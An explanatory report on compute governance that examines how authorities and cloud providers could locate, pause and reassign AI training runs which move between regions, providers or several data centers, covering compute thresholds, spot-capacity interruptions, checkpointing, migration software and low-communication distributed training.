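# Locating, pausing and reassigning AI training runs that can move between cloud providers

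## Training runs on rented computers, and why authorities want to find them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. For the largest models, it takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and many developers rent the chips instead of owning them. A rented run can move, because the company renting out the machines may take some of them back before the job ends, and the job then restarts elsewhere, possibly in another country. A run can also use machines in different buildings at the same time, supplied by more than one company. Governments have imposed legal duties that depend on how much computation goes into a model, and researchers have proposed that the companies renting out machines should help enforce them. These duties are easiest to apply and enforce when the run is one job in one building.

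### How large a training run is

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training uses data to adjust these numbers repeatedly, and each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of such operations during training. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. People often confuse FLOP, which measures an amount of work, with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

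Chips in a real training run do not reach full speed. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 41% of its maximum. Some of the loss comes from chips waiting for one another. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models the same run, also lists slow machines, uneven loads, overheating and pauses to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model from which training can resume) as causes.

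Taking 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for an H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, works out as follows:

- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours
- 6.9 million ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 694 hours, or 29 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. This is ten times as much as a run of 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 chips can complete in 29 days or 2,500 chips in 116 days. The total chip-hours are the same whether the chips are in one building or four.

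These estimates depend heavily on the assumed maximum speed of the chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10^26 operations take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which is 130 million chip-hours, nearly twice the figure above. Lower utilisation explains only part of the gap. At the same utilisation, but with the maximum speed calculated from Meta's numbers, about 39,000 chips would be enough. The paper presumably assumes a slower version of the chip. Anyone who converts a customer's chip-hours into FLOP must also assume a speed, and can be wrong by a factor of two even if the arithmetic is correct.

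An accelerator is a chip designed for AI work, such as the H100. A node is a single computer, often with eight accelerators, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes that can share a job. A data center is the facility that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Meta's run used 2,048 nodes, with the chips divided into 128 groups of 128. Each group worked on its own copy of the model, and the groups processed different data in parallel, exchanging results over a fast network.

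### The companies behind one run

The developer designs the model and decides what the job does. The provider rents out computing capacity and controls the hardware. It may lease space from a separate data-center owner, who has the building and the power supply. It may also sell through a reseller, in which case the provider's invoice names the reseller. The chip supplier sold or exported the accelerators.

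One company can play several of these roles. Meta trains on its own machines, and Google both develops models and rents out capacity. But Heim, Fist and colleagues expect many developers to keep renting, because large data centers have a high upfront cost and big operators run them more cheaply. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, call it impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own facilities. Large providers spread their data centers over many countries, partly to serve customers quickly and partly to keep a local failure from bringing down the whole service.

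A company in Singapore with a parent in China might rent capacity from a reseller whose machines are in Malaysia and use chips from the United States. Four governments are then connected to the training run, and none of them can see all of it from its own records. A US export rule issued in November 2026 targets roughly this arrangement. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, said the rule was meant to prevent the use of remote access, through data centers in third countries, to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* in the National Law Review (2026), the rule covers access through an intermediary and takes into account where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. It also covers customers who train models on behalf of companies in the restricted countries, according to the law firm Katten's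 *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### The case for watching computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer needs data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can easily copy data or a published algorithm, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four consequences of this.

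Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. One that Amazon announced, with 20,000 H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can disconnect a user and that two users cannot use the same capacity at once. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. The supply chain is concentrated, with one company making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

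Finding training runs matters largely because computing power affects how well the resulting model performs. Sastry and colleagues point to scaling laws, the finding that a model's basic measures of performance improve smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters. The laws predict performance on individual tasks less well.

It is easier to deny people access to chips when the chips are rented. Egan and Heim observe that a country cannot take back a chip it has exported or control what the chip does, whereas a provider can shut off rented access at any stage. Providers also count chip-hours to bill their customers. Governments already use banks similarly to check and report on customers, and airlines to verify passengers and refuse boarding.

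Detection is the weakest of the four. Satellite images can show a data center but not which models are being trained inside it, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an authority would need the owner to monitor and report this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Exclusion is also limited, because a provider can cut a customer off only from its own machines. This matters a great deal for runs that can move to another provider.

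### Four roles for providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues divide what a provider could do for a regulator into four roles and judge how feasible each one was in 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and machines against theft and attack | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps information on customers and on the capacity they use | High; providers already collect most of it for billing and maintenance |
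| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much computation it uses | Likely for large jobs; checking the code or data itself requires access that providers do not normally have |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends a customer's access | High for a whole account; not yet possible for one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data |

An authority may want to stop one training run, but a provider can more readily close the whole account that runs it. This matters little if the account has no other jobs. But if it also runs a hospital's software or a chatbot with millions of users, closing it would shut down those services too, even though no one ordered that.

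The scheme also assumes that the provider and developer are separate companies. When a developer trains on its own machines, or has close financial ties to its provider, both gain from rapid progress and have reason to agree on a false report. Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases. They had in mind a US executive order that had begun to require reports on large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the roles now describe what providers could do more than what US law requires of them.

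### Locating, pausing and reassigning

An authority that deals with a particular run has up to three tasks.

Locating a training run means establishing which machines it runs on, where they are, who controls them and which developer is using them. An official who finds the building still needs to identify the provider to know whom to contact. The official also needs to know which country the machines are in, because their authority may not extend there.

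Pausing a run means stopping the computation on every machine that carries it, and keeping it stopped, while preserving a checkpoint so that the run can resume if the authority later allows it. Heim, Fist and colleagues list several possible grounds for a pause, including a run that uses more computation than its approval permits and a developer on a US export blacklist. They also mention milder measures, such as reducing the capacity available to a job. Pausing also involves the provider's role as securer, because the checkpoint is a nearly finished model that someone could steal.

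An authority that wants to reassign a training run may want to continue the run on other machines, for instance with a provider under its own jurisdiction, or to give the run's machines to other users. Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" for something broader, which includes subsidising computing for academics and slowing or speeding AI development as a whole. Only the narrower sense is needed for a single run, and it still depends on locating and pausing the run. If an authority gives the machines to someone else but a checkpoint survives elsewhere, the developer loses some capacity and perhaps some days, but may still have the run.

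### How a run departs from one job in one building

A training run can change location over time. Providers sell some capacity, most commonly spot capacity, at a discount because they may reclaim it at short notice, and a job with a recent checkpoint can continue on different machines. A report of the run's location is therefore correct only as of a given date, and an order that names a site may arrive after the job has left.

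A run can also occupy several sites at once. In 2024 Heim, Fist and colleagues still wrote that training large systems required chips in the same place, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that training across many data centers would make runs harder to detect if it became practical. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) surveys attempts at this, both by single organisations and by communities that pool their machines, as was done for the model INTELLECT-1. It gives Llama 3 as an example of the first, because Meta has a scheduler that assigns jobs across its clusters. The example seems not to fit, since a scheduler can choose a site for each job without any job running at two sites, and Meta's own paper describes training on up to 16,000 chips out of a group of 24,000. The difference matters to an authority trying to stop a run, because a job placed by a scheduler is in one location at a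 time, while closing one site of a job spread over several may only slow it down.

Finally, several companies may supply the run. They need not be in different buildings, since two resellers can sell capacity in the same data center. A run can also move or spread between data centers while staying with one provider. A single provider can fairly easily track a run across its own data centers, but when several providers supply it, each sees only its own part and none has a record of the total. Heim, Fist and colleagues worry that developers might split runs this way on purpose to keep each part below a reporting threshold, as money launderers split bank deposits. According to Sastry and colleagues, large orders for computing power can take months or years to fill. A developer in a hurry may therefore have an innocent reason to buy from several sellers.

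### Computation as a rough measure of danger

The main objection to all of this is that the amount of computation is too weak an indicator of how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year, so the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to gradually changes. A small specialised model could also be dangerous while a very large one is harmless. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after the main training run may improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, although in 2024 it usually took about 1% of the main run's computation. Hooker, whose 2024 critique they set out to answer, doubts that training compute tracks risk well enough and expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

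Heim and Koessler concede most of the premises, but they want a threshold on training compute to serve only as a first filter. It would pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and decisions about safeguards would then rest on tests of those models. A first filter has to be inexpensive and available early. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Capability tests give more information about risk, but they can't be run until there is a model to test.

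The reply works well for locating runs, where a poor filter at worst leads to an unnecessary inquiry or a missed one. It gives less support to pausing them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Ordering a run to stop only because it has passed 10^26 FLOP seems to use a threshold in this way. Heim and Koessler do allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift them when they prove unnecessary. A short pause while someone examines the model would fit that description, but an indefinite pause would need evidence about the model that chip-hours can't provide.

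## How a training run survives the loss of its machines

Large training runs lose machines every few hours. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, and attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. No developer could train a model of this size without a way to recover from such failures. Recovery doesn't require the same machines, so a run can also restart elsewhere when a provider reclaims its machines.

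### Reserved, on-demand and spot capacity

Providers rent out machines on several terms. With reserved capacity, the provider promises machines to one customer for a fixed period. With on-demand capacity, the customer starts and stops machines at will, if any are available, and pays for the time used. Spot capacity is unused stock that the provider rents out at a lower price because it may reclaim the machines.

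Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells reserved capacity for AI as Capacity Blocks. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* explains that the customer books machines for a future date and AWS places them close together on a fast network. The customer pays in advance, and the AWS service terms allow no cancellation, change or refund. AWS may shut the machines down without notice during the last 30 minutes of the booking. In July 2026, it extended this period to 60 minutes for its largest units, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

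A three-year commitment cuts the price of renting Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100, by more than half. In March 2026, Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*, a third-party calculator, listed a machine with eight B200s at $113.93 an hour on demand, or $14.24 per chip, compared with $6.15 per chip with the commitment. In a Capacity Block, a B200 cost $12.36 an hour from July 2026 and an H100 in the US $5.19, after AWS's second price rise of the year (Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations*, 2026). AWS revises these prices with supply and demand (AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*). At $5.19, the 6.9 million chip-hours of a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $36 million.

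Spot capacity is much cheaper. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* advertises discounts of up to 91% on the on-demand price, and Microsoft up to 90% on Azure, its cloud service. For AWS, Chakravertty and Rayyan (2026), in *Argus*, give a range of 60% to 90%. A developer that could do the whole $36 million run at a third of the price would save $24 million. In exchange, it would have to accept these terms:

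| Provider | Notice before the provider takes a spot machine back | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Two minutes; none in advance if the customer has chosen hibernation | AWS needs the capacity, or the spot price reaches the customer's maximum |
| Google Cloud | None by default, then up to 30 seconds to shut down; an optional 120-second notice is in preview | Any, at any time |
| Microsoft Azure | Up to 30 seconds, if the customer has asked for notices | Microsoft needs the capacity, or the price exceeds the customer's maximum |

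Customers can't count on getting this notice. AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices* describes the two-minute warning as "best effort", and under its service terms AWS may stop a machine without notice when the price reaches the customer's maximum. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* offers up to 30 seconds' notice, but its guide to evictions calls 30 seconds the minimum, so an engineer has to plan for less. Google Cloud doesn't let customers see why it took a machine back.

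On-demand machines are safer, but the provider can still interrupt or terminate them. Google Cloud gives one hour's notice before it interrupts a standard machine with accelerators. AWS's terms let it terminate or replace any rented machine because of failure, retirement or "other AWS requirements". This wording is broad enough to cover reserved machines too.

### From the warning to the restart

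Chakravertty and Rayyan timed an interruption on AWS. They ran a small image-recognition job on spot machines and sent it a reclaim warning that their software could not distinguish from a real one. One second after the warning arrived, the software signaled the training program to stop, and the program saved a checkpoint to online storage. The machine was empty within seven seconds of the warning. About 75 seconds after that, a replacement on another machine had loaded the checkpoint and resumed training, losing only the unfinished pass through the training data.

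The same sequence takes longer in a larger job. It starts when the provider posts an interruption notice where software on the machine can read it. AWS advises customers to check for a notice every five seconds, and it also sends an earlier signal when a machine's risk of interruption is high. The training program then tries to finish a checkpoint. If there isn't enough time, the run has to restart from the last completed checkpoint.

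When a training run loses one machine, the others usually have to stop too, because they exchange results at every step and some hold parts of the model that the others need. Spot machines also tend to disappear together. In *Ding-Dong Ditch*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) ran groups of ten spot machines on AWS and Azure and recorded 2,635 interruptions. In 92.9% of cases, another machine of the same type in the same zone (a part of a provider's region) was interrupted within three minutes. They attribute this to the provider serving all customers who want that type from a shared pool. Keeping a few spare machines therefore protects a run well against a broken chip but poorly against a provider taking back capacity.

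The orchestrator, the software that decides where a job runs, now has to find new machines, which is harder than keeping the old ones. Every three minutes, Kim and colleagues compared how many of their machines were still running with how many new ones of the same type the provider would have granted. On AWS, the number still running was higher 22% of the time and lower less than 1% of the time. A run that has just lost its machines has to make a new request when the provider has few machines available.

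Once the provider grants machines, they need the right software and a copy of the checkpoint. In *SkyNomad*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that this stage took about six minutes for models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. They saved time by copying the checkpoint to the new region while the provider was still preparing the machine. The training program then loads the weights, finds its place in the training data and redoes any work it had done since the checkpoint.

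### How much data a run has to carry

A checkpoint holds more than the weights. The optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each weight, keeps running averages of past adjustments, and a run that resumes without them doesn't continue in the same way. A common arrangement needs 14 bytes for every parameter: 2 for the weight as the chips use it, 4 for a more precise copy and 4 for each of two running averages. A model with 13 billion parameters then has a checkpoint of about 180 gigabytes. For a model with a trillion parameters, sent over a link of 100 gigabits a second:

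- 10^12 parameters × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes
- 14 terabytes × 8 = 112 terabits
- 112 terabits ÷ 100 gigabits a second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

Over a link a tenth as fast, the transfer takes a little more than three hours. Real checkpoints can also be larger. Li and colleagues moved about 500 gigabytes for their 14-billion-parameter model, including duplicate copies, which is about 36 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint would be 36 terabytes and take 48 minutes to transfer over the faster link.

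A provider's notice gives a large run little time to save its state. By the same arithmetic, a link of 100 gigabits a second can carry 1.5 terabytes in two minutes, enough for a model of about 107 billion parameters, and in 30 seconds it can carry enough for 27 billion. A big cluster has many links, and each machine can save its own share of the model at the same time, so an emergency save may still succeed if the storage can absorb the data fast enough. But the notice might not come, so no developer would rely on it to protect weeks of work.

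### How often to save

Developers therefore save at regular intervals. Frequent saves cost time, and infrequent saves mean that the run repeats more work after each failure. Let S be the time one save takes, T the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. The share of time spent saving is S ÷ T. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves, so each one costs T ÷ 2 of work, and the share of work that the run has to repeat is T ÷ 2M. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal:

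- S ÷ T = T ÷ 2M
- T² = 2SM
- T = √(2SM)

For Meta's run, with an assumed save time of one minute:

- M = 54 days ÷ 419 ≈ 186 minutes
- T = √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes
- repeated work = 19 ÷ (2 × 186) ≈ 5%

If training stops during each save, saving takes another 5% of the time. Meta reported that more than 90% of the time went into useful training, so its saves probably took less than a minute or happened while training continued.

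Runs on more chips fail more often, and at the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes. If each save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be about eight minutes, and saving and repeating lost work would together take up a quarter of the run. If each save took five seconds, they would take up about 7%. Developers of the largest models therefore have a strong reason of their own to make saving and restarting fast. Frequent saves also mean that a run stopped suddenly by a fault, a provider or an authority loses minutes of work rather than weeks.

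### Software that moves a job by itself

SkyPilot is an open-source orchestrator that works with many clouds. The user describes the job once: the type and number of chips, the software to install and the command that starts the training. SkyPilot compares prices, requests machines, installs the software, starts the job and monitors it. If the provider takes the machines back, SkyPilot requests others. According to Li and colleagues, it usually tries other regions from cheapest to most expensive until one has capacity. The training program still has to save its own checkpoints.

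Li and colleagues built SkyNomad on top of SkyPilot to make better choices about when and where to move. It tests each region every two hours by requesting a machine and cancelling it at once, and uses the results to estimate how long a machine there would last. It then works out what an hour in that region would be worth:

net value per hour = V × (L − d) ÷ L − price − transfer cost ÷ L

Here V is the value of an hour's progress, which rises as the job falls behind its deadline, L is the expected life of the machine in hours, and d is the time needed to start it. In one test, a job lost its machine after 5.6 hours, and V was about $2.60. A machine in another region cost $1.81 an hour and would probably last four hours. With a six-minute start, each hour there was worth about $2.50. Moving the checkpoint cost $2, or $0.50 an hour over four hours, which brought the total cost to $2.31 an hour.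 This was less than the value of each hour, so SkyNomad moved the job. When time is running out, it switches to on-demand machines.

The test jobs fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a narrower task) on AWS, with four to eight accelerators in a single machine. Each needed about 30 hours of computation, and all finished within the 45-hour deadline. SkyNomad cost 10% to 55% less than the best system confined to one region and 4% to 44% less than a system that followed SkyPilot's policy. In one of the regions, spot machines of the required type were unavailable more than 70% of the time, so a job confined to that region had to use expensive on-demand machines.

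One job managed by SkyNomad ran in three countries in about a day, and nobody chose any of them at the time. It began in the western United States and moved to Ohio after 5.6 hours. After four interruptions there, SkyNomad moved it to Japan at 13 hours. The job lost its machine again at about 16 hours, waited almost four hours for a worthwhile price and resumed in Germany. A few hours later SkyNomad found cheaper capacity in Ohio and moved it back. All these moves were within one provider's cloud. Li and colleagues leave moves between providers to future work, partly because they expect higher transfer costs.

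Such mobility isn't essential to the savings. In a simulation based on spot availability at Google Cloud, a job cost $650 when SkyNomad could use 13 zones around the world and about $700 when it was restricted to the United States. Restricting the job to Europe, where only two regions were available, raised the cost to $950. On these figures, a developer that uses spot capacity within the US would lose little by agreeing to keep the job in the country.

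### Whether a forecast beats regular saving

If software could foresee an interruption, a run could save just before it and skip most of its regular saves. Kim and colleagues tried to predict when a group of spot machines would stop being fully available. To check capacity at almost no charge, they sent 336,033 requests for 68 types of machine and cancelled each before the machine started. Their best models scored about 0.90 for predictions three minutes ahead and 0.85 for an hour ahead, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a simulation of database queries on ten small machines, holding back new queries when trouble seemed likely cut lost work by 27% to 46%. Holding back queries also left machines idle after false alarms, more so with longer forecasts.

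Those queries had to restart from scratch when a machine disappeared, but a training program with checkpoints doesn't. Chakravertty and Rayyan's comparison is more relevant to that case. They ran 80 trials of a synthetic training job, using four policies and four interruption rates. At the fastest rate, with an interruption every two minutes on average, an unprotected job wasted 202 seconds. Waiting for the provider's two-minute notice before saving only reduced the waste to 169 seconds. Saving at regular intervals reduced it to 4.3 seconds without forecasting interruptions.

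The policy that relied on prediction wasted nothing but completed only one run in five. It acted ten minutes before each expected interruption, so it was almost always saving and moving. With a suitable lead time, prediction did slightly better than regular saving. In a separate test, two seconds were enough because the test job could save almost instantly, but a trillion-parameter model might need minutes. The forecasting model was also weak evidence for prediction, because Chakravertty and Rayyan had trained it on jumps in spot prices rather than actual reclaims. Based on these results, regular saving is the safer choice, and a developer can use it anywhere without knowing when the provider will reclaim machines.

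### From eight chips to sixteen thousand

None of these experiments comes close to a frontier run, meaning one that produces a model among the most capable of its time. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest job on physical chips, which combined three types of accelerator on a platform with 24 accelerators.

| Work | Accelerators | What ran on them |
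|---|---|---|
| Chakravertty and Rayyan | None; ordinary processors in the AWS test | A small image-recognition model with a 3.8-megabyte checkpoint |
| Li and colleagues | 4 to 8 | Fine-tuning of models with 4 and 14 billion parameters |
| Wang and colleagues | 24, with simulations of up to 64 | Training of several language models |
| Meta's Llama 3 run | Up to 16,384 | Training of a model with 405 billion parameters |

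Meta used about 680 times as many chips as Wang and colleagues and at least 2,000 times as many as Li and colleagues. The recovery method also worked at this scale, through 419 interruptions, but Meta was replacing faulty parts in a cluster it controlled rather than finding 16,000 chips elsewhere.

Spot capacity gets less attractive as a job grows. If each machine has a probability p of being reclaimed in a given hour, the chance of losing at least one of N machines in that hour is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Chakravertty and Rayyan calculate that this is 56% for 16 machines and a p of 5%. A run on 10,000 chips needs 1,250 eight-chip machines, and even with a p of 0.1% it would have a 71% chance of losing at least one every hour. The formula assumes that machines are reclaimed independently, but Kim and colleagues found that they are not. A large run would probably have fewer separate interruptions than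 the formula implies, but lose more machines in each.

The terms of large contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to establish what frontier developers rent. The standard products suggest that they don't rely on spot capacity for their main runs. Google Cloud doesn't sell its A4X series of AI machines as spot capacity. Even AWS's standard reservations are too small for those runs. AI Radar, a site that summarises AWS announcements, puts the limit at 64 machines in one Capacity Block and 256 across all of an account's blocks. At eight chips per machine, that is 512 and 2,048 chips. A developer that wants 10,000 or more chips in one cluster presumably has to negotiate a contract or build its own cluster.

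However, a run can reach a legal threshold without being at the frontier. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 2,048 chips would complete 10^25 FLOP in about 141 days, and the longest booking is six months, according to AI Radar. If AWS's network lets the separate blocks work as one cluster, a single customer could reach the EU's figure with standard reservations. Further training of an existing model needs even less compute. If it used 1% of 10^25 FLOP, 256 chips would finish it in about 11 days. That is still well beyond the published spot experiments, but such a job is more likely to run on revocable capacity than the training of a new frontier model.

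### Moving the data or finding the machines

In Li and colleagues' tests, the size of the checkpoint limited how much jobs moved between regions. Sending 500 gigabytes to another region cost $10 to $40. Chakravertty and Rayyan put the spot price of a machine with eight A100 chips at roughly $12 an hour, so one move could cost as much as renting that machine for three hours. SkyNomad mostly kept its largest job within one region.

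For a large run, by contrast, moving the data costs far less than renting the machines. Li and colleagues found charges between $0.02 and $0.14 a gigabyte, so moving 14 terabytes would cost $280 to $1,960. Ten thousand H100s at $5.19 an hour cost $51,900 an hour, so the most expensive of these transfers costs about as much as renting them for a little over two minutes. Charges between providers may be higher, but they would have to be many times higher to add much to the cost of the run.

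The training data is larger than the checkpoint but still small enough to move. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. At four bytes each, they fill 60 terabytes and take 80 minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second. The text doesn't change during the run, so a developer can copy it to a second site in advance. Images and video would take far longer to send, so copying them in advance is more important.

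Finding replacement machines limits recovery more than moving the checkpoint does. A link of 100 gigabits a second could carry the checkpoint of a model with 77 trillion parameters in a day, but the run also needs thousands of chips that are free at the same time, have enough memory and share a fast network. Li and colleagues found that 16 H100s were available in at least one of six regions about 99% of the time. That figure can't be extrapolated to 16,000 chips, because a provider that often has 16 to spare in each region may never have a thousand in any of them. Sastry and colleagues observe that large orders can take months or years to fill, which is better evidence at this scale.

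A developer can widen the search by accepting mixed types of chip. Wang and colleagues did this because their own cluster often lacked enough identical chips. Their software divided the work according to each chip's speed and memory, and trained up to 1.79 times as fast as a standard program on the same mixture. It also recovered up to 4.38 times as fast as an earlier system designed for spot machines, by using the parts of the checkpoint that the surviving machines still held and downloading only the rest. But some ways of dividing a model work poorly with unequal groups. With one of them, training slowed by 8% to 49% for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and by more for larger ones.

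The shortage doesn't constrain a developer that already has a second large cluster. The developer can pause or shrink the jobs running there, load the checkpoint and continue training. Most of the delay comes from the transfer and restart. An authority trying to judge where a large run could go next would learn more from a list of the developer's other reservations than from the spot market. A developer with only smaller clusters would have to train the model across several of them simultaneously, which requires a different training method.

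## How one training run is spread over several sites

Training across several clusters at once is difficult because the chips exchange results continually, and the links between sites are usually slower than those inside a building. A developer can build links fast enough to keep the sites synchronized, or change the training method so that the sites exchange results less often.

### Why the chips exchange updates

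At each training step, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which describes how to change every weight so that the model fits that batch better. In data parallelism, which Meta used for Llama 3, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own part of the batch, so the gradients differ. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same change, which keeps the copies identical. Without the averaging, the developer would end up with several different models, each trained on part of the data.

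The gradient has one number for every weight. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, it takes up 200 gigabytes. If a site has to exchange that much at every step, and a step takes 10 seconds:

- 200 gigabytes × 8 = 1,600 gigabits
- 1,600 gigabits ÷ 10 seconds = 160 gigabits a second

If the sites exchange the same amount only every 100 steps, they have 1,000 seconds for it and need 1.6 gigabits a second.

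Distance also adds delay. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI explains that every connection along the route takes some time and that light travels through fiber at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Over 1,000 kilometers, the fiber alone adds 5 milliseconds each way. This hardly matters for an exchange every 10 seconds, but it matters much more within a group of chips that share one copy of the model, because they need one another's results many times in each step. Developers therefore usually keep each copy in one building and place different copies at different sites, so every site needs enough chips to hold the whole model.

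Some developers have split a single copy of a model between sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the company Pluralis Research compressed the results passing between a model's layers by up to 100 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

### Data centers that work in step

With enough fiber between them, several data centers can do the same calculation as one large cluster. The resulting model is no worse, and the only cost in training is the time spent on the exchange. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that cost for a run drawing 10 gigawatts, more than the largest US power plant can supply. The imagined run uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and a fiber network 4,800 kilometers long. It trains a model with 72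 trillion parameters, using about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, in 100 days. The estimate goes as follows:

- 2,000 trillion tokens of data ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps
- 100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step
- 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1,150 terabits to send at each step
- 1,150 terabits ÷ 6,000 terabits a second ≈ 0.19 seconds
- 0.19 seconds + 0.02 seconds for the light to travel ≈ 0.22 seconds with rounding

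Even if the chips sit idle during every exchange, training takes no more than 5% longer. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for building the data centers.

This is a feasibility estimate for a network that nobody has built, and it depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research on smaller runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. At that size, the imagined run would have to complete a step every 0.27 seconds to finish in 100 days, and a 0.22-second exchange would nearly double the training time. A run with far more data can probably use larger batches than DeepSeek did, but how much larger is uncertain.

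Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power there, because long links add points of failure and every site needs its own permits. But several companies already train models across more than one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites reports by OpenAI and Google that they trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 this way. The distances between the sites are not public. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Microsoft plans a network for training across its regions. There is good reason to think that frontier runs use several buildings, but much less evidence that they span a continent.

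### Exchanging updates less often

In low-communication training, each site takes many training steps alone before exchanging anything with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to at least 1993. One version is local SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which Sebastian Stich analysed in 2018. SGD is the basic method of adjusting a model's weights one batch of data at a time. In local SGD, each site runs SGD on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically average their weights.

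DiLoCo (2023) adapted this approach to language models. Suppose two sites start a round with a weight at 1.00, and after 100 steps one has moved it to 0.90 and the other to 0.96. Plain averaging would give 0.93. DiLoCo instead treats the average change, −0.07, as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the weight, its new value will be below 0.93. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that this second optimizer gives much better models than plain averaging. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

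DiLoCo reduces the total data that the sites send, but they still send each update all at once and wait for the result. In the example above, a link of 1.6 gigabits a second takes 1,000 seconds to carry the update. If the sites stopped training for that long after every 1,000 seconds of work, the run would take twice as long. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) avoids most of this waiting by dividing the weights into fragments, exchanging them at different times and letting training continue in the meantime. Each site then receives the shared result a few steps late, which makes little difference to the model. The sites can also send each number in 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined saving at about a hundredfold compared with exchanging at every step.

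The sites still had to keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) removes this constraint. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared version of the model and runs on ordinary processors. Each site sends it fragments and carries on training. The syncer needs contributions from only a minimum number of sites, which was one in most of the experiments, and then waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data:

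weight of a site = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Both figures are measured from the site's last update. A site that has dropped out gets a weight of zero. After a long absence, it copies the current state from another site before rejoining.

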